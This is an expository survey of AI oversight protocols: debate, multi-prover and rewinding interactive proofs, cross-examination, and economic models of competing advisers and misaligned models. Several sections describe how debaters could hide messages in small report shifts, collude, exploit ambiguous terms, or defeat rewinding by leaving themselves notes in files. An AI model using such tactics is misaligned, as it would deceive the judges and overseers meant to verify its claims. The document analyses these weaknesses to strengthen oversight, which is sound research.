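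Holland and colleagues measure the effect using the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports a probability at every step. She shifts her reports slightly up or down to convey hidden information. Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge successfully and hardly affects her chance of winning, but over many steps the transcript can reveal a lot. Larger shifts reveal more but are easier to catch.

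A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge a consistent drift across many reports, even if each one is accurate enough by itself. This limits how far Alice can shift her reports in one direction, but it requires more checking by the judge. Alice can still hide information in other ways, such as through her choice of evidence.

Debaters could also use these hidden signals to coordinate. That would not weaken a guarantee that holds against every possible opponent, because such a guarantee already allows for a coalition that communicates in private. But it would be a problem for any protocol that relies on keeping debaters apart yet lets them read each other's statements.

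## Questioning several debaters separately

In the protocols considered so far, every debater can read the whole debate, and adding debaters at best preserves a guarantee proved for two. Complexity theory has a setting where a second party lets the judge check more than it could with one. The judge questions the two parties separately, and neither learns the other's questions or answers.

### What a second prover adds

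Complexity theorists call the judge the verifier, and a party that tries to convince it a prover. The provers have unlimited computing power and may lie, while the verifier runs in polynomial time and can choose its questions at random. With one prover, the verifier can check answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class that two-debater debate can settle. In 1990, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that with two provers who cannot communicate, the verifier can check answers to every problem in NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every yes answer has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time, so the proof can be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and theorists generally believe it is much larger.

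The theorem holds even if the provers work together to deceive the verifier, so it does not matter whether they are opponents, how they divide a reward, or whether either of them is honest.

Detectives use the same method on suspects. Suppose Alice and Bob claim that three guests each had their own bedroom in a house with only two bedrooms, front and back. The claim is impossible, but it shows how separate questioning exposes a false story. The detective picks a guest at random for each suspect, possibly the same guest for both, and asks which bedroom that guest had. The answers must match if the guest is the same and differ if the guests are different. The table shows what happens if Alice and Bob have agreed to put guests 1 and 3 in the front bedroom and guest 2 in the back.

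| | Bob's question: guest 1 | Bob's question: guest 2 | Bob's question: guest 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's question: guest 1** | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| **Alice's question: guest 2** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Alice's question: guest 3** | Fail | Pass | Pass |

At best, they pass in seven of the nine cases. Any story they share puts at least two guests in the same bedroom, so they fail in at least two cases, and if they tell different stories, they fail in at least three. Over 20 rounds of fresh questions, their chance of passing every time is about 0.7%. A single suspect who answered both questions could always pass by choosing the second answer to fit the first.

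If the list of guests is exponentially long and only one pair has clashing rooms, a few random questions would almost never find that pair. In protocols for NEXP, the verifier therefore asks the provers about an encoded version of the story. The encoding is a polynomial, and changing one entry in the story changes most of the values the verifier might ask for. The verifier compares the two provers' answers to check that both come from one fixed encoding.

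*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) presents a working protocol of this kind. It checks proofs that a logical formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Such a proof can be exponentially longer than the formula, but the verifier's running time grows roughly in proportion to the formula's length. On formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary proof checker. The provers, however, took about 150 times as long as a standard program for solving such formulas.

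### Plans made beforehand and messages sent during questioning

Alice and Bob agreed on their story before the questioning began. The theorem's limit of seven cases in nine holds even when they do this and also choose random numbers in advance.

Alice and Bob can do better if they can send messages during the questioning. If Alice can send Bob one bit, such as whether her question is about guest 3, they can pass in eight cases out of nine. With two bits, she can tell him which guest she was asked about, and they can always pass. Alice always says "front", and Bob says "front" if he is asked about the same guest and "back" otherwise.

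If the provers can communicate freely, they are equivalent to a single prover, and the verifier can again check only PSPACE. But *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall, 2026) proves that two provers can still convince a verifier of any true claim in NEXP, and of a false one only with small probability, when the leak is as long as any chosen polynomial in the length of the problem. To see how a leak helps the provers, suppose any plan for defending a false claim passes at most one check in ten. One bit from the first prover lets the second choose between two plans, so together they pass at most two checks in ten. Each further bit can double this limit, so the verifier needs a protocol in which a single plan rarely succeeds. One way to achieve this is to ask many sets of questions at once. The questions must be longer than the leak, since otherwise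 one prover could forward its questions to the other.

The verifier still has to rely on someone to keep the provers apart. Czerner and colleagues point out that it cannot determine from the answers whether two provers are independent, and conclude that these protocols can provide safety but are unsuitable where security is needed. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because a debater trying to mislead the judge is a security problem. But a developer has an advantage over a detective, because the developer controls the computers that the debaters run on.

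### Cross-examination in debate

In 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI proposed using separate questioning within a debate. They had been running debates between people about difficult physics problems, and found that the dishonest debater could often escape by changing what a term meant. For example, the dishonest debater might claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), by saying that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If the opponent attacks either count, the debater can defend the first by listing 2, 3 and 5, or the second by listing 5 and 7. Each count is right if "between" includes both ends of the range, but then the total counts 5 twice.

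Here the honest debater could explain the trick. That can be much harder when the concepts are unfamiliar and the word limit is short. In one of the physics debates, "the iceberg's displacement" could mean the displacement of the ice alone or of the ice and a large air bubble inside it, and the argument depended on both meanings.

Under cross-examination, a debater can question a separate copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning is now convenient. If it says that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the honest debater attacks the addition. If it says that 5 is excluded, the honest debater attacks the count of two, because only 7 is left. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the honest debater quotes an answer to the judge only when it is useful.

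Barnes and Christiano's proposal includes a proof that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose the dispute is about a computation of 2<sup>n</sup> steps that uses more memory than anyone could write out in the debate. A dishonest debater can describe the contents of the memory vaguely and fill in the details later. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask fresh copies of its opponent for one digit of the memory at one step. Since the copies have no information about the debate, their usual answers define a complete record of the computation, as if the opponent had written it all down at the start. The honest debater can then repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation, as in the prime-counting debate, until only one step is left and the judge reads the few digits relevant to it. If the dishonest debater changes a digit, the honest one can quote the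 copy's answer as evidence against it.

The proof assumes that the honest debater knows how the copies would answer, which the proposal justifies by making both debaters copies of the same model. The proof also assumes unlimited computing power, so cross-examination does not solve the obfuscated arguments problem, where neither debater can find the flaw in an argument.

This version still has only two debaters with rewards of their own. Its additional power comes from questioning a debater in isolation. Adding a third debater who could read the whole transcript would not provide that power.

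In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) study the same idea without an honest opponent. Their verifier saves the state of a single model, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model cannot fit its second answer to the first question because it does not remember that question. They prove that a prover the verifier can rewind is as useful as several provers who cannot communicate, provided that rewinding erases everything. The guarantee fails if the model can leave itself a message in a file or database that the verifier does not restore. This condition is hard to meet for an AI agent with tools and internet access.

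Guan and colleagues note that the theorems for PSPACE with one prover and NEXP with two do not hold in general for computations that consult a black box such as human judgement. The PSPACE result for debate still holds, because the opponent finds the error and the judge checks only a small part of the argument. Guan and colleagues therefore keep to computations that can withstand a small fraction of wrong answers, as in *How to Avoid Debate*. A false result then requires many false answers, so the verifier can find one by checking a random sample.

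### Neural Interactive Proofs

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained neural networks to act as provers and verifiers. Their theory covers seven protocols. In nip, a verifier questions one prover over several rounds, and in mnip, it questions two provers through separate channels. A variant of mnip adds more verifiers to ensure the provers reveal nothing beyond the answer. If the provers have unlimited computing power, nip corresponds to PSPACE and mnip to NEXP.

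In mnip, the verifier aims to give the right answer even on the hardest inputs, while the two provers share the objective of making the verifier accept. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that valid two-prover proofs correspond to approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond with a joint plan. In the proof, they treat that plan as one player's strategy, much as we can treat a coalition of dishonest debaters as a single opponent. However, the separate channels in mnip limit what that player can do.

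In the first experiment, small networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points each were the same graph with the points rearranged. Verifiers using nip learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, while debate and mnip brought no improvement. The task suits a single prover because the verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover to find its counterpart in the other. This strategy was harder to learn with two provers.

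The second experiment is closer to oversight. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and the provers were copies of the stronger GPT-4o. For each programming problem, the researchers took two correct solutions written by people and had a model insert a subtle bug into one of them. The median bug changed seven characters. In each of eight training rounds, the models held conversations about the programs, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the conversations that had earned them a reward.

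All the protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The gains in accuracy were largest for nip and mnip, at around 11%, so mnip's second prover made little difference on average. It may have helped on the hardest programs, since mnip had the fewest test cases that the verifier got wrong in all ten of Hammond and Adam-Day's runs.

Debate did less well, but its result depended on the training method. A debater arguing for rejection needs to find only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line, and the verifier learned to reject too many programs. Training made this worse because it kept only the conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly, and those were mostly rejections. A second version of the training replaced the verifier's guess with the correct answer in some conversations, starting with 80% and falling to none. Under every protocol, this reduced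 the number of cases where the verifier was always wrong, and debate did particularly well. It also greatly raised the average accuracy of the verifier trained alone, so part of the protocols' original advantage came from a weakness in the training.

It is also unclear whether mnip's results came from comparing the provers' answers. In the paper's two sample conversations, the verifier never asks both provers the same question. The second prover may have helped simply by answering more questions. A version in which both provers could see the whole conversation would have tested this.

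### Copies that agree without a message

Two copies of a model can give the same false answer without communicating, because they have the same weights and learned from the same data. A judge should therefore not count their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence.

This objection doesn't affect the NEXP theorem, which already allows the provers to have identical plans. If Alice and Bob were copies of one model, they would still fail in at least two of the nine cases. The thesis *Zero-Knowledge Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* warns that some provers can do better than any advance plan allows by giving correlated random answers without communicating. Provers could do this by sharing entangled quantum particles, but models running on ordinary computers don't have them.

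The theorem works because no story supporting a false claim can pass every check its questions allow. Questions in ordinary language rarely have this property. If a model has falsified a test report, every copy can say that the test took place on Tuesday and the software passed. Separate questioning establishes what the story is, but in cross-examination the honest opponent still has to find where it conflicts with something the judge can verify. The wording of a question can also reveal its purpose. If the honest debater asks about the number 5 only when attacking the second count, a copy asked about 5 may be able to guess the attack.

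Using different models might help, because they are less likely to share a mistake. Hammond and Adam-Day did not test this, since all their language-model provers started as GPT-4o. Using different models would also weaken the argument for cross-examination, which assumes that the honest debater can predict what its opponent's copies will say. Two different models could still follow the same plan if they had a way to agree on one.

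The judge can also choose its questions at random. Guan and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simple version of this. The verifier questions one prover, then picks one of its q questions at random, puts it to a second prover and rejects the claim if the answers differ. If the first prover has changed its story anywhere, the verifier has at least a 1/q chance of noticing. Suppose a prover that the verifier can rewind has at most an ε chance of getting a false claim accepted. With two provers and one repeated question, the chance is at most

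1 − (1 − ε)/q.

If ε is 1/3 and the verifier asks 20 questions, this is about 97%. Guaranteeing a chance below 1% would take 136 repetitions, compared with five for the rewinding protocol.

Guan and colleagues also tested the rewinding protocol on a computation that combined up to 67 million guesses about a handwritten digit. The verifier consulted the black box about 76 times and, for the largest computations, took an eighth of the time needed to run them directly. All the provers were honest, so the test measured how much work the verifier did, but not how often the protocol catches a model that lies. The computation was also a simple majority vote, which the verifier could have estimated without any prover by sampling the guesses.

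A designer could also reward debaters for exposing inconsistencies. The provers in mnip have no such incentive, because they share a reward for acceptance. Rewarding one copy whenever it contradicts another would give even honest copies a reason to disagree. Cross-examination avoids this by rewarding the opponent for the contradiction instead, although an unscrupulous opponent could ask questions so vague that two honest copies would answer them differently.

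The evidence for this approach is informal. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples. Because they could not copy their human debaters, they let a debater return to an earlier point in the debate if the opponent's answer seemed to have changed. They also suggested teams of two, with the absent teammate answering the same question, but had not tested this.

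They also worried about training models this way because they suspected that the game has no equilibrium. A debater does better when its copies agree with each other and its opponent cannot predict their answers. If it chooses its answers at random, the copies will contradict each other, but if it does not, the opponent can predict them.

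## Competing advisers in economic theory

Cross-examination forces a debater to give information it would rather withhold. Economists have long asked whether competition between advisers can do the same on its own. In their models, one or more advisers, called senders, choose how much to reveal to a decision-maker whose choice matters to them. Many of these models allow any number of advisers, so they address the effect of adding a third more directly than most debate theory does.

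### Advisers who can prove what they say

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts studied advisers who can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, because the decision-maker can verify any disclosure. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows what the adviser wants.

Suppose a seller has a machine that passed between zero and five safety tests, and can prove each pass. A seller with five passes will show all five. A buyer who sees fewer can conclude that there were at most four, so a seller with four passes will show all four, and so on down. A seller who shows nothing must therefore have a machine that passed no tests. But this works only if the buyer knows that the seller has the results and wants the machine to look good. A naive buyer who takes silence to mean an average machine will overpay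 for a bad one.

If the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for the buyer's naivety. Suppose a rival has the same test results as the seller and gains whenever the buyer thinks less of the machine. If the buyer's estimate is too high, the rival proves the true result, and if it is too low, the seller does. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the finding that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, for every possible state of the world, at least one adviser wants that state to be known. A third adviser therefore helps only in states that neither of the first two wants to reveal.

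Proposition 9 on feature debate uses similar reasoning, since it assumes that any one debater can reveal every feature that matters. Neither result applies when the argument is too long for one adviser to present.

### Two drug firms that keep quiet

Advisers often choose what to find out as well as what to pass on. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. An adviser chooses a test, such as a clinical trial, before anyone knows the result, and the decision-maker sees both the test and its result. The adviser cannot falsify the result but can choose a test that is likely to help its case. Gentzkow and Kamenica model several advisers choosing tests at the same time, and begin with an example in which competition leaves the decision-maker knowing less.

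Two firms each sell a drug. For any patient, each drug has a 20% chance of working well, independently of the other. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half are cautious and buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to work. Each firm wants to sell to as many patients as possible and decides whether to publish a test showing which patients its drug would help. The table lists firm 1's share of all patients first.

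| | Firm 2 stays silent | Firm 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 stays silent** | 1/4, 1/4 | 2/5, 1/5 |
| **Firm 1 reveals** | 1/5, 2/5 | 17/50, 17/50 |

If both firms stay silent, they split the half of patients who always buy, so each gets 1/4, and the cautious half buy nothing. If only firm 1 reveals, it sells to the 1/5 of patients its drug would help. Among the other 4/5, those who always buy choose firm 2's untested drug, so firm 2 gets 2/5. If both reveal, they also sell to the 36% of cautious patients whom at least one drug would help, so each gets 1/4 + 9/100 = 17/50.

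Each firm sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the firms agreed to maximise their total sales, both would reveal their information and together sell to 68% of patients instead of 50%. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the coalition would help patients.

The result changes if each firm can also test its rival's drug. If both firms are silent, one can raise its own share from 1/4 to 2/5 by publishing a test of the other's drug, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. This is a reason to let debaters criticise each other's answers instead of only defending their own.

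Adding a third firm also ends the silence, according to this section's own calculation. If all three firms stay silent, each sells to 1/6 of patients, while a firm that reveals alone still sells to 1/5. In equilibrium, exactly one firm reveals. The two silent firms then also sell to 1/5 each, and either would sell to only 9/50 if it revealed too. With four firms, three reveal in equilibrium.

*Competitive Information Disclosure by Multiple Senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) proves a more general result of this kind. In its model, similar advisers each disclose information about the quality of their own proposal, and the decision-maker picks one. Each adviser discloses more as the number of advisers grows, approaching full disclosure as that number goes to infinity. This is probably because an adviser with many rivals wins only if its proposal looks better than all the others, so it has little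 to gain from making a poor proposal look average.

### When competition reveals at least as much as a joint plan

Gentzkow and Kamenica ask when competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the advisers want. They compare competition with what they call the collusive outcome, in which the advisers maximise their combined payoff. One outcome counts as more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second.

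Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting Blackwell-connected if, whatever the others reveal, each adviser can alone add enough information to reach any more informative outcome that the advisers could produce together. They prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient to ensure that, whatever the advisers' preferences, the collusive outcome is never more informative than an equilibrium. Even then, the two outcomes may be hard to compare, because one could reveal more about a drug's safety and the other more about its benefits.

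Suppose the advisers' joint plan would reveal more than they reveal in equilibrium. The plan gives them a higher total payoff, so at least one of them prefers it. In a connected setting, that adviser could produce the same outcome alone by revealing more, so the advisers were not in equilibrium after all. If the setting is not connected, some adviser may want a more informative outcome but be unable to produce it alone. When the others are indifferent, they have no reason to help, and the advisers reveal less than they would under the joint plan.

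In slides for *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica explain the idea with a simpler game. Each player picks a whole number, zero or higher, and everyone's payoff depends only on the total. A player can always raise the total alone but can never bring it below what the others have contributed. The total may therefore be higher than every player would like, but it cannot end up below the total that is best for the group.

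Limiting how much each adviser can reveal can keep information hidden even when all of them want it known. Suppose several advisers most want the public to know two facts, but would rather it knew neither than only one. If each adviser can reveal both facts, the public learns both. But if each can reveal only one, it is an equilibrium for all of them to stay silent, because an adviser who spoke alone would make the outcome worse. Debaters can face a similar problem when each is allowed fewer arguments than the whole case requires.

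Zero-sum payoffs lead to a stronger result. Suppose all advisers can use the same tests, the setting is connected, and the payoffs add up to a constant. Suppose also that no two outcomes leave every adviser indifferent between them. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that the advisers, however many there are, then reveal as much as possible in every equilibrium. If they could reveal more, at least one of them would gain from it, because they cannot all lose.

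Full disclosure also withstands coalitions here if every adviser can reveal everything. A coalition that leaves out one adviser cannot hide what that adviser reveals. A coalition of all the advisers could hide information, but its members could not all gain, because their total payoff is fixed. The majority game was different because no debater could secure anything alone.

However, the condition on indifference is demanding. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that zero-sum advisers reveal everything in every equilibrium exactly when their payoffs satisfy a condition called global nonlinearity. With only two possible states of the world, the condition holds if one adviser cares what the decision-maker believes. But *Emergent Alignment via Competition* points out that it cannot hold when there are more possible states than actions. A judge who answers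 yes or no to a question about a complicated world has only two actions and many possible states, so the theorem does not guarantee full disclosure, though the judge may not need to know everything to answer correctly.

### When another adviser means less information

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, show that adding advisers does not make the set of equilibrium outcomes less informative if each adviser can choose any test. Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, identify three assumptions behind this result: advisers can correlate their tests in any way, they choose at the same time, and they do not choose at random. They show by example that if any one of these assumptions fails, adding an adviser can reduce the information revealed.

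An example from *Competition in Persuasion* shows why correlation matters. Each adviser can order any number of independent repetitions of an experiment. Alice most prefers a total of zero, and Bob most prefers a total of one. Both rank two second and every other number lower. With only Alice and Bob, no equilibrium has two repetitions or fewer. If there are none, Bob orders one. If there is one, Alice orders another. If there are two, one of them does better by cancelling repetitions they ordered.

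Carol now joins Alice and Bob. She does not care about the outcome and orders two repetitions. Alice and Bob cannot cancel her order, and neither wants more repetitions, so two is now an equilibrium. Every equilibrium without Carol has more than two. If Alice and Bob could have ordered the same two repetitions as each other, neither could have cancelled them alone, and two would have been an equilibrium even without Carol.

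Another small example shows that timing matters. Suppose an adviser can reveal nothing, part of the evidence or all of it. Alice likes partial disclosure best, then none, then full. Bob likes no disclosure best, then full, then partial.

| Who advises | What the decision-maker learns |
|---|---|
| **Alice alone** | Part |
| **Alice and Bob at the same time** | Everything |
| **Bob, then Alice** | Everything |
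| **Alice, then Bob** | Nothing |

When Alice and Bob choose at the same time, both reveal everything, because Alice would rather reveal part than nothing and Bob would rather reveal everything than part. When Bob goes first, he reveals everything because he knows that Alice would follow silence with partial disclosure. When Alice goes first, she knows that Bob would follow partial disclosure with the rest, so she stays silent, and so does he. Adding Bob can therefore increase or reduce how much the decision-maker learns, depending on when he speaks.

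In *Sequential Persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) prove that adding an adviser at the start cannot make the outcome less informative, but find that adding one later can. Advisers who move in turn never reveal more than they would if they moved at the same time. Letting any adviser except the first speak more than once does not help either. This last result may not count against the long exchanges typical of debate, because an adviser in the model can disclose any amount of information in a single turn, while debaters make short statements and often need further turns to answer an objection.

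When advisers randomise, each one cannot know how much the others will reveal, so it cannot add exactly the amount that would produce its preferred outcome. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that a setting that is connected when advisers are predictable can therefore stop being connected when they randomise. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that disclosure costs nothing. If it is costly, each adviser may leave the work to the others, and adding advisers would give each one more people to rely on.

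### A laboratory test with one and two advisers

Wenhao Wu and Bohan Ye tested the theory on 197 students in a paper also called *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021). A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue ones, and a student acting as decision-maker guessed its colour. Without any advice, the best guess was blue, which was right 70% of the time.

In the version with one adviser, the adviser earned money whenever the decision-maker guessed red. The adviser chose a perfect detector, a biased one or none at all, and the decision-maker saw both the choice and the result. The biased detector always reported a red ball correctly but reported a blue ball as red 20% of the time. It therefore reported red in 44% of cases, and a ball reported as red had a 68% chance of being red. A decision-maker who reasons well should still guess red after that report, so the adviser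 would get a red guess 44% of the time with the biased detector, compared with 30% with the perfect one.

The second version added an adviser who earned money from blue guesses. This adviser saw the first report and could use a detector that sometimes reported a red ball as blue. If the two reports conflicted and both detectors were biased, blue was the better guess. If the first adviser used the biased detector and everyone else played well, the guess would be red only 24% of the time, so theory predicts that the first adviser will switch to the perfect detector.

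The second adviser helped. A decision-maker who made the best use of the reports would have been right 95.6% of the time, up from 87.9% with one adviser. Students' actual guesses were right 93% of the time, up from 86%. But the first adviser still chose the biased detector more often than any other, about 48% of the time, down from 66%. Wu and Ye attribute 73% of the improvement to the information the second adviser added and only 27% to the change in the first adviser's behaviour.

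The second advisers often failed to choose the best reply, and decision-makers sometimes misread conflicting reports. As a result, the first advisers earned about the same from the biased detector as from the perfect one, so they had little reason to change. Competition disciplines an adviser only if its rivals and the decision-maker are good enough to punish a misleading report. The experiment did not include a third adviser.

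### Competition among misaligned models

Collina, Goel and colleagues, in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this approach to a user who consults several AI models, none of which shares the user's goals. The game has four steps:

1. Each model's developer commits to a conversation rule, which determines what the model will say in any conversation. In practice, this means training the model and releasing it.
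2. The user learns these rules and decides how to question the models.
3. The models see information that the user does not, and the user talks to each of them privately.
4. The user takes an action a. The user's payoff u(a, y) and each model's payoff U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) depend on the action and on the true state of the world y.

The models' goals can all differ from the user's, but some mixture of them must come close. Formally, there must be weights w<sub>i</sub> of at least 0 that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

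|Σ w<sub>i</sub> U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the models' payoffs. If we can plot three models' goals as points on a plane, the hull is the triangle with those points as its corners.

Suppose three models help a user choose a holiday. Each model's objective favours a good trip for the user, but also includes its own preferences about flights and luxury hotels, which the user does not share. The table shows how much each model adds to or subtracts from the user's payoff.

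| Model | If the trip includes a flight | If the hotel is a luxury one | Weight in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | +0.2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **B** | −0.2 | +0.2 | 1/4 |
| **C** | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1/4 |
| **Mixture** | 0 | 0 | |

If we plot the two biases, the user is at (0, 0), inside the triangle formed by the three models. No single model is aligned with the user, but the mixture is, so ε is 0.

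The main theorem is that in every Nash equilibrium, the user's expected payoff is at most 2ε below what a single perfectly aligned model would provide. It also requires that if any one model switched to the rule an aligned model would use, the result would be the same whichever model switched. This is true if an aligned model could teach the user which action is best, because the user would then take that action regardless of which model explained it.

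The proof is short. In equilibrium, no model gains by switching to the aligned rule. If E<sub>switch</sub> and E<sub>eq</sub> stand for expected payoffs after such a switch and in equilibrium, then for every model i

E<sub>switch</sub>[U<sub>i</sub>] ≤ E<sub>eq</sub>[U<sub>i</sub>].

Multiplying each inequality by w<sub>i</sub> and adding them up gives the same inequality for the mixture. Since the mixture is within ε of the user's payoff, apart from the constant c, it follows that

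E<sub>switch</sub>[u] − ε ≤ E<sub>eq</sub>[u] + ε.

After the switch, the user does at least as well as with a single aligned model, so in equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with that model.

A second version drops the condition about switching. The user evaluates all the models and then relies only on the best one. If the best model were more than 2ε worse than an aligned one, at least one developer would gain by offering the aligned rule and winning the user over. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, also study a decision-maker who picks one adviser. They find that the decision-maker gets the full benefit of the advisers' information if the advisers are even slightly uncertain about each other's preferences. According to Collina and colleagues, that result assumes that any adviser might be perfectly aligned, which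 the convex-hull condition does not require.

A variety of goals is enough only if the models also respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and who initially believes there is a 2/3 chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor earns 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and 0 for an acquittal. The defence lawyer earns 2 if an innocent defendant goes free, 1 if a guilty one does and 0 for a conviction. The judge's payoff is always the sum of theirs.

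Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence chooses a test that clears every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones, which is just enough to make the judge willing to acquit. The judge's expected payoff is then 5/3, compared with 2 from knowing the truth. But a prosecutor who knew the defence's test could double their own expected payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing the truth. Clearing only a few of the innocent defendants would raise it to almost 5/3, because the judge would then convict everyone else. The defence would then have reason to change its own test. Once neither lawyer can gain by changing, the theorem guarantees the judge an expected payoff of 2.

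### Evidence for the convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of language models come closer to a user's goals than any single model does. They wrote 100 variations of a prompt, treated each as a separate model, and looked for the mixture that best matched a target set of ratings. One target was the average human rating of films in MovieLens, a public dataset. The other was moral judgements on 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset.

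The best mixture chosen from 100 prompts, with weights that add up to 1, had a mean squared error about 71% lower on MovieLens and 52% lower on ETHICS than the best single prompt. Dropping the requirement that the weights add up to 1 increased the reduction on MovieLens to 75% and left the reduction on ETHICS unchanged. Without that requirement, the best mixtures used only about 26 of the prompts for MovieLens and 18 for ETHICS. On survey questions about American social and political issues, mixtures of up to nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than the best single model did.

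The ETHICS result is weaker evidence than it looks because the target judgements came from GPT-4.1 mini, the same model that answered the 100 variations, so any bias in the model affected both the target and the answers. MovieLens is a better test because its target came from people. There, a simple average of the prompts did worse than the best single prompt, which suggests that the prompts tended to err in the same direction, so their errors didn't cancel out. Both tests also measured the average error, whereas the condition as stated limits the error for every action and state.

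To test the theorem, Collina and colleagues simulated the version of the game in which the user picks one model. They used two invented tables of payoffs and one based on MovieLens, with up to five or six models. Each model began with the rule that was best for it. The models then took turns switching to any rule that would lead the user to pick them and raise their own payoff. The user's payoff never fell below the predicted bound, though it sometimes equaled it. On the MovieLens table, this process gave the user more than the worst possible equilibrium for about a quarter of the groups of models. In most cases, adding a second model brought a significant improvement.

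### Collusion and shared biases

The paper does not analyse coalitions, so the following argument is original to this section. The paper's theorem covers every Nash equilibrium. If models make a secret agreement that none of them gains by breaking alone, the agreement is an equilibrium and the user still gets the guaranteed payoff. The guarantee can fail if something binds the coalition's members, such as a shared reward, or if they meet repeatedly and can punish whoever breaks the agreement.

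A coalition with a shared reward acts as one player, so its members contribute a single point to the convex hull instead of one each. Suppose models A and B in the holiday example maximise the sum of their payoffs. Averaging their biases gives a bonus of 0 for flights and +0.1 for luxury hotels. The triangle shrinks to the line segment between that point and model C, which does not contain (0, 0). The best remaining mixture has a bias of about −0.067 on flights and 0 on hotels. The constant c can absorb half of this, so ε is about 0.033 and the user could lose up to 0.067.

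The loss depends on how the coalition weighs its members' interests. If A counted twice as much as B, as it does in the original mixture, the line would pass through (0, 0) and the guarantee would be as strong as before. In general, a coalition does not weaken the guarantee if it weighs its members in the same proportions as the mixture that matches the user, but nothing in training would make those proportions likely.

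Shared biases are a more basic problem because they need no coordination. Suppose all three holiday models gain an extra 0.3 whenever the user books a luxury hotel, perhaps because they learned from the same advertisements. Their hotel biases become +0.3, +0.5 and +0.1, so every mixture favours luxury hotels. The best one, half A and half C, has a hotel bias of +0.2, so ε is 0.1 and the user could lose up to 0.2. Adding more models helps only if some are biased against luxury hotels. In general, the user is outside the convex hull whenever all the models err in the same direction on something that affects their choices. Copies of the same model don't enlarge the hull.

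Collina and colleagues give a reason to expect that a large group of models would satisfy the condition. If developers all aim at the user's goals, and their errors are independent and average to zero, the mean of many models' goals is probably close to the user's. By their formula, with ten actions and ten states, 415 models are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. But if the errors have a common part, adding more models does not remove it from the mean.

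### Applying the results to debate

The convex-hull theorem does not help if debaters care only about winning. Suppose three debaters each defend an assigned answer and earn 1 if the judge picks it. Any mixture of their rewards depends on which answer the judge picks but not on whether it is true, while the judge's payoff is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. No mixture can get closer to the judge's payoff than ε = 1/2, so the theorem guarantees the judge no more than the worst possible payoff. Such a debate may still succeed, since other results show that opposed advisers will disclose everything under the right conditions.

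Even a very small preference for the truth changes this. Suppose each debater also receives a small reward η whenever the judge's answer is true. The three debaters' rewards for winning always add up to 1, so their total reward depends only on whether the answer is true. The theorem doesn't require the weights to add up to 1, so each debater's reward can be given a weight of 1/(3η), which makes the weighted sum equal to the judge's payoff plus a constant. The argument fails if η is negative. As in Sornwanee's model, the sign of a tiny preference can therefore matter more than the number of debaters.

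All the theorems about Bayesian persuasion assume a decision-maker who reasons better than a real judge. This decision-maker applies Bayes' rule correctly, knows how each adviser chooses what to reveal, and takes that into account. In feature debate, the judge ignores how debaters select their evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no adviser can obscure what the others reveal by adding useless messages, so the worst an adviser can do is reveal nothing. A debater facing a weak judge can do more harm than that. For example, the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues won by writing longer and longer critiques.

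Debaters also tend to know more than the advisers in these models, who choose their tests before they know the results and cannot misreport them. A debater may already know the true answer, choose its argument accordingly and make a false claim. Competition can have the effects described here only if the decision-maker can check such claims, as in the work of Milgrom and Roberts.

Collina and colleagues relax one of these assumptions with a user who does not always take the best action but is more likely to take actions that seem better. This user gives honest estimates throughout the conversation and still updates them perfectly. The guarantee then requires that the user's information and the models' information overlap more than they complement each other, and that the conversation be very long. For a choice between two actions, with a 5% chance of failure, the published bound requires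 about 120 trillion rounds to reduce the error in the user's estimates to 0.1.

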